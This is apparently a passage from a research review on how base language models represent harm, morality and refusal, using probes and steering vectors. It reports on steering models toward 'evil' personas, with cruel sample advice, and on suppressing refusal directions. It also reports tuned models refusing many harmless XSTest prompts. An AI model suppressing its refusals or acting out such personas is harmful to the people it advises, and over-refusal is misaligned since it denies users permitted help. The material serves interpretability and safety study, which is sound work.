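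Shared vocabulary could still explain the result. A scene about mockery and a Reddit complaint about a bully both use words for mockery. The AUCs are mostly around 0.6, so a classifier that only counts words might do equally well on the posts after training on the scenes. The paper's robustness checks don't test this possibility because they only try other measures of separation.

The social-norm control may also be weaker than it seems. The paper variously describes the comparison posts as social-norm posts, non-moral posts and posts without the foundation's label. If they are posts about everyday matters, the researchers controlled for convention only when they built the directions. The Reddit test would then compare moral talk with ordinary talk, which are easier to tell apart than cruelty and rudeness.

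### Tests in which the words give little away

Tsatsos used XSTest, a test set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words. For example, it pairs a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) with one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, Llama-3.1-8B and three from the Qwen2.5 family, and tested them only on types of prompt absent from their training data. Tsatsos also chose the layers without using the test prompts, unlike in the Reddit study. The probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier using only the text. The activations evidently contained information about the requests that simple patterns in their wording did not reveal.

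The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a second set of prompts that other researchers had written in a different way. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier, and the lead for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts, 29–42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes therefore responded at least partly to how dangerous a request sounds.

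Post-training did not remove whatever the probes were detecting. When Tsatsos applied each base model's probe unchanged to the chat-tuned version, the AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.006 and +0.027.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) addresses both word-spotting and the timing of learning by probing 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. One set of sentence pairs differed in a single morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted". Probes reached 70% accuracy on these by step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the start of training. In the other set, the action stayed the same and milder words changed its moral meaning. For example, a woman lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him, or a man gives his last loaf to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Probes reached 70% on these at about step 5,000, when the model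 had processed roughly 10 billion tokens, less than 1% of its eventual 2.2 trillion.

The order of these milestones proves little, because the first set is also easier for a word counter. A better test is whether a probe works on sentences whose key words did not appear in its training data. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of the four kinds of sentence in the milder set and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost no key words with the others. On the finished base model, the probes averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for a word counter. At the start of pretraining, accuracy on the same test was 55%.

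This is stronger evidence than the Reddit result that a base model combines words into something like a moral judgement, although it comes from one small model. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant, and a trained model, unlike a word counter, represents unpleasant words similarly, so a probe trained on one kind of sentence could work on another by detecting unpleasant tone. Tone is unlikely to explain everything, because accuracy was at least 80% on all four kinds of sentence, and in the loaf of bread example the less pleasant word, "hungry", belongs to the kinder act. Ruling tone out would take a full set of pairs in which the kinder act has the harsher word.

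### When harm directions begin to steer

Maruyama and Pace also tested at what point in training a harm direction becomes useful for steering. They took directions from six checkpoints, added each one to the finished chat-tuned model and had another model judge its answers to a mix of harmful and benign questions. Without steering, the chat-tuned model refused about 32% of the questions. The earliest directions were so long that they reduced the output to nonsense, and even after rescaling they did not control refusals reliably.

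From about step 100,000, adding small multiples of the direction raised refusals predictably without breaking too much of the text. Step 100,000 is about 7% of the way through the main pretraining stage, which Reblitz-Richardson puts at 1.4 million steps. Directions from post-training checkpoints were much more effective, and small amounts greatly increased refusals. Steering the other way, towards harmlessness, reduced refusals only modestly.

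The early directions could separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.9 but could not steer the model, as expected if they mostly tracked words. They may also have failed because the model's internal axes shifted later in training, so a once-meaningful direction no longer pointed the right way. The later directions succeeded, but the link between harm and refusal belonged to the chat-tuned model. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining had produced a direction that post-trained layers could use, but not that the base model's own layers would have responded in the same way.

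## Steering moral concepts and character in base models

Three studies from 2026 add vectors directly to base models, which tests how those models' own layers respond. Between them, the studies measure ratings on a moral questionnaire, a narrator's self-descriptions, and short texts about a character who may be cruel.

### Pushing on a moral questionnaire

Yu and colleagues steered the same seven pairs of base and chat-tuned models whose activations they had read. They added the direction for a foundation such as Care at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model rated a statement from the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2). The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The added direction changes only the prediction of the next token, so the model never writes a sentence in this experiment.

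The researchers expressed the strength of the push, ρ, as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length. They tried ρ = 0 and pushes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in each direction, then fitted a straight line to the seven results:

change in score = *k* × ρ

The number *k* is the dose-response slope. If a push of 0.2 raises the Care score by 0.2 points and a push of −0.2 lowers it by 0.2, then *k* is 1.

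Yu and colleagues repeated this at every layer and kept the most responsive layer among those with a positive slope, a *p*-value of at most 0.05 and a line that explained at least 90% of the variation in the seven results. Of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, 68 had such a layer. The two exceptions were Care and Authority in the chat-tuned version of Qwen3-30B, so all seven base models had a qualifying layer for all five foundations.

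This result is weaker than it sounds because the probabilities change smoothly as the vector grows, and almost any smooth response is nearly linear when the vector is small. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so a random vector might well pass the filter in at least one of them. The published results include no comparison with the slopes of random or unrelated vectors.

The Care score could also rise for a reason unrelated to morality. A vector that only made high digits more likely would raise it, along with every other score that rewards agreement. Yu and colleagues report how each vector changes the score for its own foundation, which doesn't rule out this explanation.

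### Base and chat-tuned versions compared

In all four Qwen pairs, the base model was easier to steer, with a slope roughly two to four times that of the chat-tuned version. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the chat-tuned model was easier to steer. The Llama slopes were 0.41 for the base model and 1.42 for the chat-tuned one, and the Mistral slopes were 0.13 and 2.62, a twentyfold difference.

Multiplying these slopes by 0.2 gives the shift at the strongest push. The base Llama's score moves by about 0.08 points on the five-point scale, and the chat-tuned Llama's by 0.28. For Mistral, the shifts are 0.03 for the base model and 0.52 for the chat-tuned one. The base Mistral model passed the filter, but its answers hardly changed.

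These results rule out the claim that base models are generally harder to steer, but they don't support the opposite claim either. Several features of the measurement also make it hard to attribute the differences to the effect of post-training on the models' moral concepts.

Part of the Qwen2.5-7B base model's advantage could come from the choice of layer. In their check on general ability, Yu and colleagues list the steering layer as 18 for the base model and 3 for the chat-tuned one. The residual stream is longer in deeper layers, so the same ρ adds a longer vector there, and the researchers warn that this inflates slopes. The comparison is cleaner for Llama-3.1-8B, where the listed layer is 14 for both versions, and there the chat-tuned model moves more.

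The layer listed for the base Mistral model is 31, the last of its 32. Because no layers follow it, a vector added there acts almost directly on the scores of the digits. Since the researchers picked the most responsive layer, the earlier ones must have responded even less, or too irregularly to qualify.

Steering also shifts a model's average rating less when the model is already confident in its answer. Suppose a vector makes a rating of 5 one and a half times as likely relative to a rating of 4. A model that was evenly split between the two goes from an average of 4.50 to 4.60. A model that gave 5 a 99% probability goes from 4.990 to 4.993, a shift about thirty times smaller. Post-training may have made the Qwen models more confident in their answers without weakening their moral directions. Their answers to a separate question about political views fit this explanation. Steering had no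 measurable effect on the answer in any of the three chat-tuned Qwen2.5 models, as one would expect if the model always gave the same digit. Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training discourages models from taking explicit political positions.

Base models may be easier to disturb in general, but that alone can't explain the pattern. Steering lowered the base Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score more than its chat-tuned version's. But the base Mistral model's score fell about as much at the highest steering strength, and its moral answers hardly changed.

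Without steering, the chat-tuned Qwen3-30B scored 26.45% on this version of MMLU, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. A 30-billion-parameter chat model knows far more than that, so reading its answer from the first token's probabilities evidently does not work. Yu and colleagues score the moral questionnaire the same way, so this model's slopes and its two failures are difficult to interpret.

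The choice of vector can matter about as much as the stage of training. In four models, two of them base models, Yu and colleagues replaced each foundation's direction with a combination of the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to it. The new vectors had steeper slopes in 17 of 20 cases. A line fitted across the cases had a slope of 2.57, similar to the gap between base and chat-tuned Qwen models. A base model that seems hard to steer with one vector may respond well to another.

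### What happens to Care

Care was the easiest of the five foundations to steer in the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Its score rose by 0.239 points for each unit of added vector length, compared with 0.041 for Authority. These figures use absolute length instead of ρ, so they cannot be compared with the slopes above.

In a further experiment on base models, Yu and colleagues built a vector from Care scenes minus Authority scenes and tested whether it also changed answers to a questionnaire from a different theory, Shalom Schwartz's account of basic human values. Two of Schwartz's values, Benevolence and Universalism, are close to care. Benevolence concerns the welfare of people one knows, and Universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature. A push towards Care should raise both, as well as their average score, and should lower Tradition, Conformity, a broader Conservation score and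 political conservatism.

This is a better test than the original questionnaire. The vector contrasts two moral concepts, so general moral tone should largely cancel out. The researchers also subtracted each model's average rating from its answers on the values questionnaire, which removes any general drift towards high digits.

| Model | Predicted shifts out of 7, base | Predicted shifts out of 7, chat-tuned | Benevolence slope, base | Benevolence slope, chat-tuned |
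|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 6 | 0.099 | 0.367 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 | 6 | 0.078 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 5 | 0.982 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7 | 3 | 0.657 | −0.021 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 2 | 0.052 | −0.231 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 7 | −0.075 | 0.163 |

For both base and chat-tuned models, 34 of 49 shifts in each group were in the predicted direction, compared with about half expected by chance. However, the outcomes overlap: when a model's Benevolence and Universalism scores both rise, so does their average. These counts are therefore weaker evidence than 49 separate tests would be.

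Five of the seven base models moved in at least six of the predicted directions. This is the study's best evidence that a base model connects care with related values, because the vector came from one-sentence scenes about bystanders and the questions came from a different theory. But several of the shifts are tiny. The Qwen2.5-14B base model moved in every predicted direction with a Benevolence slope of 0.001. Only the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models moved substantially, and even the strongest steering raised the 7B model's Benevolence score by just 0.2 points.

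The base Mistral model moved in the wrong direction on all seven outcomes, even though it had passed the original filter for all five foundations. A linear response on one questionnaire evidently does not guarantee that the vector represents the intended concept.

### A direction borrowed from the Assistant

Questionnaires test concepts that the researcher has named in advance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took a direction that represents the default character of chat-tuned models and tested what it would evoke in base models never trained to play that character.

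To find the direction, the researchers had chat-tuned models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions for each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers kept the answers in which another model judged that the role was evident, and averaged the activations over the words of those answers. They also averaged the activations over the model's answers to the same questions with no role assigned. The Assistant Axis is this no-role average minus the average of all the fully played roles.

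Adding this vector to chat-tuned models makes them less likely to depart from their usual assistant character. Lu and colleagues tested it with prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character, such as a people trafficker, and then ask for that character's advice. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant reduced that share significantly, mostly because the models redirected their answers towards something harmless.

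Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. They then had the base models complete openings about the narrator's purpose ("My job is to") or traits ("I would describe myself as"). They generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise them and sort them into eight to ten categories.

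As steering towards the Assistant grew stronger, more narrators had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer described a religious or spiritual purpose. More of them called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's narrators also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant character mostly comes from helpful, harmless human characters that the base model had already learned, and that post-training later added associations such as being an AI. They reason that the link between this direction and therapists must come from pretraining because post-training did not change the base model's weights. The completions also describe people, which is evidence against the idea that the vector simply evokes chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data.

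A second result supports them. The researchers ran the base version of Gemma on role-played answers written by its chat-tuned version, and found the main dimensions along which the roles differed. The top three dimensions in the two models had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, so the base model already distinguished a consultant's answers from a ghost's in much the same way as the chat-tuned model. Because the chat-tuned model wrote all the text, this result only shows how the base model represents roles in text it reads.

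The steering experiment goes further than reading the model's activations. But its direction, like the vectors that Ghosh and colleagues took from Llama-2-7B-chat, came from another model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the base model would ever use that direction without steering.

How the researchers built the vector also explains some of its effects. Subtracting the average role removes whatever ghosts, prophets and bards have in common. In chat-tuned models, steering strongly away from the Assistant often produces mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards it should therefore reduce spiritual language in a base model, even if that model has no concept of a helpful character. Professional style is another possible explanation. "My job is to" could open a website biography, and those usually describe friendly consultants. Steering with a vector for businesslike prose would test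 this. If that also produced therapists and kindness, the case for an inherited character would be weaker.

The main limitation of the base-model experiment is that it did not measure harm. Lu and colleagues call the inherited characters "harmless", but they observed only the jobs and adjectives the characters used to describe themselves. A consultant may advise a company on hiding a safety defect, and a person who calls himself kind may be lying. Their work on the chat-tuned Qwen 3 32B shows that a vector for resemblance to the Assistant does not measure harmlessness, though the two are related. When they assigned the model a role and then asked a harmful question, the roles of angel and demon lay at a similar distance from the Assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. Across roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers, between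 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value.

### From answers to conduct

A questionnaire score is poor evidence of how a model would write a story in which a character finds a crying child. In the questionnaire, the vector acted on one token, and the statement being rated already named the moral issue. In a story, the model would have to identify the issue itself and keep responding to it over many sentences.

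Even without steering, language models' judgements of concrete cases do not always match their abstract moral principles. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that found such gaps and described them as moral hypocrisy. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence comes from a questionnaire-style task and that they did not measure side effects on refusals, bias or toxicity.

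A chat-tuned model usually writes as one character, so its conduct is what that character says and does. A base model may write as a nurse in one document and a murderer in the next, so its "conduct" can mean either how its characters behave or how its text would affect someone who followed it. A cruel scene in a novel is harmful only in the first sense, while cruel advice to a reader is harmful in both.

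In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) steered base models towards cruelty and scored the text the models wrote. Their main model was the base version of Olmo 3 7B, and they repeated the work on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), rudeness and humour.

The researchers described a character to the model instead of instructing it to be evil. In one version, the character, Alex, wants to make others suffer; in the other, he has a strong ethical compass and tries to keep people safe. The model then continued an opening such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that were readable and showed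 the intended character. The vector is the average activation on the evil continuations minus the average on the good ones.

To test the vector, they removed the character description and generated ten continuations of up to 64 tokens from each of 20 new, neutral openings. They also made vectors and tests from two other kinds of text: short dialogues in which someone asks Alex for advice, and stories about unnamed people. The table gives the average evil score without steering, then the change each vector produced.

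| Text used to build the vector | Tested on "If Alex…" openings | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector (average score) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Character descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All the increases are statistically significant except the one from dialogues to stories. Individual continuations varied widely. For "If Alex" openings, the change of +11.2 has a standard deviation of 26.5, which suggests that most continuations stayed near zero while a minority became very cruel. If every cruel continuation scored 90 and the rest scored 0, an average of about 13 would mean that one in seven was cruel.

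Moskvoretskii and colleagues used stronger controls than the questionnaire study did. They tested random vectors of the same length, and vectors made from the same texts with the "evil" and "good" labels randomly swapped. Neither had much effect, while the real vectors for the four traits had at least three times as much. The judge therefore does not score random damage to the model as malice. People agreed with the judge on which of two texts was more evil in at least 93% of cases, though the researchers chose pairs with very different scores.

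The texts are some evidence that the model understands what harm is in a given situation. The same vector produces different harmful acts for different openings. When a colleague leaves a laptop open with confidential files, Alex recommends logging in as the colleague. When a person discovers a flaw in a system, he decides to exploit it. The model's own layers must be matching the harm to the situation. Sometimes the match is poor. Asked how to influence people without their knowledge, Alex suggests "Kill them", and the story drifts into an unrelated shooting. The judge gave that text 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence. A model could produce some of this output just by moving towards the vocabulary of violent fiction.

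Coherence was a general problem, with average scores for steered text ranging from 52 to 78 out of 100. In the evil experiments on Olmo 3, the steering vectors were half the typical length of the residual stream, two and a half times as long as the longest vector used on the moral questionnaire. Steering free text does not always require vectors this long, since the researchers steered Apertus towards rudeness with one only 0.15 times the typical length.

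The dialogue tests come closest to testing the kind of conduct that matters in a chatbot. In the "If Alex" texts, the model often describes a villain. One continuation calls him a psychopath with no conscience, which scores high for evil even though it condemns him and gives nobody bad advice. In a dialogue, the model writes Alex's actual reply to a person with a problem, so a cruel reply is harmful advice. Dialogues also had the largest increases, around 20 points. Alex is fictional, but a chatbot's replies also come from a character, which post-training has made the default.

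The experiment also helps address contamination, because vectors for evil began to work after about 0.22% of pretraining, when Olmo 3 had processed roughly 13 billion tokens. Its developers deliberately added instruction data much later, in midtraining, so that data cannot explain the early result. Chatbot text in the ordinary web data could still have contributed, although villains were common in human writing long before chatbots existed.

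Post-training changed how strongly these vectors affected the models. When the researchers added base-model vectors to the later versions of Olmo 3, the evil vector became more effective after the model was trained on example answers, then less effective after preference training. In the chat-tuned Apertus, evil vectors taken from most points in pretraining had almost no effect, while vectors for rudeness and sycophancy still worked well. The chat-tuned models answered in their normal chat format, so the differences from the base models may come from the format as well as the training. Still, the results are consistent with the questionnaire finding that post-training can make a model easier or harder to steer, depending on the model and the trait.

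Evidence that a model can be steered towards cruelty does not show that it can be steered towards care. Subtracting the same vectors could in principle do this, since one end of the evil vector comes from texts about an ethical Alex. One description at the polite end of the rudeness vector says that he takes "extraordinary care with the feelings of the people he speaks to". But the evil score starts at 1.5 out of 100, which is too low to show an improvement. Ordinary continuations are rarely evil, but most are not especially kind either. To test care, researchers would need to subtract the vector and score what Alex does for the other person, such as whether he notices that a friend is frightened and offers useful help.

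## Making base models refuse

Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that three base models already refused about half of the harmful requests they received. Many researchers had assumed that language models learn to refuse such requests only in post-training, since learning to imitate the internet seemed unlikely to make a model decline anything. Refusal therefore seems a natural place to look for a usable concept of harm, but a model can decline a request for reasons unrelated to harm, and the pretraining text of modern base models may include chatbot refusals.

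### A hundred harmful requests

Kissane and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. On 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, the base models refused 48% on average and their chat-tuned versions refused 90%.

The researchers then used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute two refusal directions for each base model, one from its own activations and one from those of its chat-tuned version. They added each direction to the base model's activations at every token, with an adjustable strength. The base models then refused more than 88% of the harmful requests, in slightly different words depending on which model the direction came from. The same method also made them refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. The researchers could suppress refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, but not in LLaMA 1. They concluded that chat-tuning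 Qwen and Gemma mostly strengthens a refusal mechanism already present after pretraining.

LLaMA 1 fits this account less well. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat-tuned version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations between users and ChatGPT, so some of that difference is ChatGPT's style. When the researchers steered LLaMA 1 with a vector from its own activations, it often replied that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. They call these replies "incompetent refusals". Answering "I don't know how to do that" to a request for a bomb recipe is a refusal, but it doesn't show that the speaker knows bombs hurt people. A method that counts refusals by their opening phrases can score it the same as a moral objection.

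In a later check, the authors tried Pythia 12B, an open model whose pretraining text dates from 2020. When the prompt only labeled the user and the assistant, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. When the authors added Vicuna's standard introduction, which describes an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, it refused every harmful request, though sometimes incompetently. The introduction doesn't mention harm or refusal, so the model must have associated assistants with refusing. However, a weak model that answered "I can't" to everything would also refuse every harmful request, and the authors didn't report how often Pythia refused harmless ones.

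### Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two tuned versions. One was Meta's chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the other had received only supervised fine-tuning, on a public collection of example answers called Tülu 3. The researchers built each refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, searched for the layer and token that steered best, and tested the result on 100 requests of each kind.

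Without steering, the base model refused 21% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. This gap is arguably better evidence that the model has a concept of harm than any effect of steering, because it appeared without a vector. The steering was meant to make the models refuse *harmless* requests. The table also includes chat-tuned Qwen and Gemma models from the paper's appendix.

| Model being steered | Harmless requests refused, no steering | With its own direction | With its base model's direction |
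|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1% | 59% | 59% (the same direction) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat-tuned | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat-tuned | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base Llama was harder to steer with its own direction than either tuned version was with its own. The base model's direction worked better in the supervised model than in the base model, but it had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised training leaves a model inclined to refuse and that later preference training reduces that inclination. Their data cannot confirm this, because the two tuned models are not successive stages of one process but were trained by different organisations from the same base model on different data.

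The supervised model's direction transferred to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests. The same direction therefore worked in two separately tuned models, while the base model's direction worked in only one of them. The base model's direction also had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from both tuned models. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, whereas directions for truthfulness stayed much the same.

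### Why the two studies disagree

Kissane and colleagues found that the base and chat-tuned versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B share a mechanism, but Du and colleagues found poor transfer between versions of the same two models. The main difference is that Kissane and colleagues put the chat-tuned model's direction into the base model, which worked, while Du and colleagues put the base model's direction into the chat-tuned model, which mostly failed.

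Both results can hold if post-training kept the base model's mechanism and added to it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The base model refuses when the first rises by at least 1, regardless of the second. The chat-tuned model refuses when their sum rises by at least 3. Let the base model's refusal direction be (1, 0) and the chat-tuned model's be (1, 3). Adding (1, 3) to the base model's activation raises the first number by 1, so the model refuses. Adding (1, 0) to the chat-tuned model's activation raises the sum by only 1, so the model does not refuse. Both models use the first number, although the cosine of about 0.32 between their directions could suggest different mechanisms.

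In the example, tripling the base direction to (3, 0) would make the chat-tuned model refuse, so strength also matters. Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength of their vectors, while Du and colleagues added each direction once, at its original length. Some of the failures in the table may therefore have happened because the added direction was too weak.

The two studies also emphasise different kinds of request. The 88% figure is for harmful requests, about half of which the base models already refused, while the table covers harmless requests, which the models almost never refused. The base directions did bring the chat-tuned Qwen and Gemma models to 100% refusal on harmful requests, but those models had started at 85% and 98%. The choice of examples could also affect the results, since Bodin and colleagues found that changing only the dataset used to build a refusal vector moved its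 average success rate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 67% and 96%.

A more controlled experiment supports the view that post-training moves the refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse by imitating example answers, by imitating answers that begin with written reasoning about safety, or by preference training. Every method shifted the refusal direction away from the starting model's. In all three families, the directions from plain imitation and preference training were closer to each other than to the direction from written reasoning. The preference-trained models were trained on a different set of prompts, so shared training data is unlikely to explain that closeness. A chat-tuned model's refusal direction evidently depends on how its developers taught it to refuse, as well as on its pretraining.

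### Chatbot text, filtering and older models

Kissane and colleagues chose LLaMA 1 because its web text predates ChatGPT. They noted that refusals in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 might come from ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data.

In a reply to Kissane and colleagues' post, the researcher Lawrence Chan raised two further possibilities. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that includes instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Chan thought the same was probably true of Qwen 1.5. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Kissane and colleagues added both points to the post as a limitation.

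Filtering can raise a model's refusal rate without adding any refusals to its training data. For example, 100 web pages might each show someone asking how to do something dangerous. On 60 of them another person explains how, on 20 somebody declines, and on 20 the conversation moves on. A model that learned these proportions would decline 20% of the time. If a filter removes 50 of the explanations, 20 of the remaining 50 pages contain a refusal, and the rate doubles to 40%. People wrote all of those refusals, but the developers made them more common by filtering out what they considered harmful.

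Older models show that base models can refuse without training on chatbot text. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, and all its web text was collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Less than 10% of its data came from other sources, such as books and code, which are unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals. Pythia refused 13% of the requests, which is further evidence. Kissane and colleagues also credit Qi and colleagues with showing, earlier in 2024, that the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data ends in September 2022, refuses. Wolf and colleagues found that the Llama 2 13B base model complied with such requests, perhaps because they used different prompts.

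Chan withdrew his comment after considering LLaMA 1's refusals. He still thought that filtering and ChatGPT text could largely explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently and follow instructions better. This reading is plausible. Human text seems to be enough to teach a model to decline, and later data may have taught models to decline like chatbots. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable than Gemma 2 and sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its bluntness may partly come from a lack of skill.

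The authors' best guess is that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online. A commenter suggested that a refusal is also a reasonable prediction for any character labeled an assistant, because assistants often refuse harmful instructions. Another added that a "henchman" would probably have fewer scruples. If the commenters are right, the model has learned how an assistant behaves, and a different character could answer the same request differently.

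The effects of pretraining data can also appear only late in post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differ in the last stretch of pretraining. All six refused harmful requests at similar rates after the same supervised fine-tuning, but after the same preference training, the version that had received safety data refused significantly more often than four of the other five. A base or lightly tuned model that rarely refuses may therefore still have learned something relevant to refusal in pretraining.

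### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

A vector that makes a model refuse a harmless request may change how the model evaluates the request, or it may only make "I cannot" more likely.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished these possibilities in chat-tuned Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that introduce the assistant's reply. They then examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for other requests it answered. The earlier activation seemed to encode whether the request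 was harmful, and the later one whether the model would refuse.

Each point yielded a direction, and adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

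The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the direction produced an affirmative answer, the opposite of a refusal. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. "No" is a typical refusal word, so a vector that promoted such words would keep the answer at "No" whatever the model judged. A reader raised a related objection online, that a true refusal would mean declining to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by "directly eliciting refusal tokens". They left open whether language models have any concept of declining beyond producing those words.

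Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the refusal direction of a small chat-tuned OLMo model partly to the repeated opening words of the refusals in its training data.

Zhao and colleagues studied only chat-tuned models, because those are the ones people use. *HARC* (2026), which aims to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together for safety, extracts them at the same two points. For base models, the separation remains a hypothesis, but it complicates the comparison by Du and colleagues. Their search chose the last token of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the fourth token from the end for the base model, which in their format is probably the last token of the request itself. They may therefore have compared a harmfulness direction in the base model with a refusal direction in the instruct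 model. This cannot fully explain the poor transfer, because the base direction also did little in Gemma, where they used matching positions.

### Refusals that miss the harm

If refusal closely followed a concept of harm, a model would refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models answer the harmless ones, using 250 prompts from XSTest, which includes the question about killing a Python process. Llama-3.1-8B refused 6% of them as a base model, 59.6% after supervised fine-tuning, and 34.4% after preference training. Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% as a base model, 36% after supervised fine-tuning, and 31.6% after preference training.

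Post-training made the models safer. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in both plain and disguised forms, the base Llama gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time and the preference-trained version 1.2%. But the tuned models began refusing many harmless questions. Tsatsos's probes had separated XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones fairly well using only the activations of base models, including this Llama. The base models therefore probably already had the information needed to avoid many of these mistaken refusals, and post-training did not teach the models to use it fully when deciding what to refuse. A model's refusal rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

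Counting refusals in base models is also difficult. Nguyen and colleagues found a refusal rate of 0.4% in the base Gemma by matching phrases, but 3.2% using Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They attribute the difference to unusually worded refusals, which is plausible. However, they also explain that Llama Guard would label a polite refusal as safe, so it is unclear whether the extra cases were refusals.

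There is also reason to doubt directions built only from refusal phrases. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, a forum post, describes a small test on nine models, some of them base models. The author built a direction from phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", then used it to score 20 sets of matched sentences. Whether a sentence was an instruction or a statement affected its score far more than whether it was harmful, and "candle" scored higher than "bomb". The author did not steer any model with this direction, and the steering studies built theirs differently, by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones.

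### "I can't" and "I don't know how"

LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals may have more in common with moral refusals than their wording suggests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) compared the two kinds using 213 matched sets of four prompts. A set might include one request for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which the model cannot know, and another for a real person's private number. Each of these had a harmless, answerable counterpart with nearly the same wording. The researchers subtracted the activations for the counterparts from those for the refused prompts to get one direction for refusals based on ignorance and another for refusals based on safety.

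In three chat-tuned models and three versions with extra refusal training, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge cases correctly. A probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety cases correctly, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The reasons for refusing became distinct mainly in the last layers. The shared direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two kinds of refusal separated words about availability from words about law and privacy.

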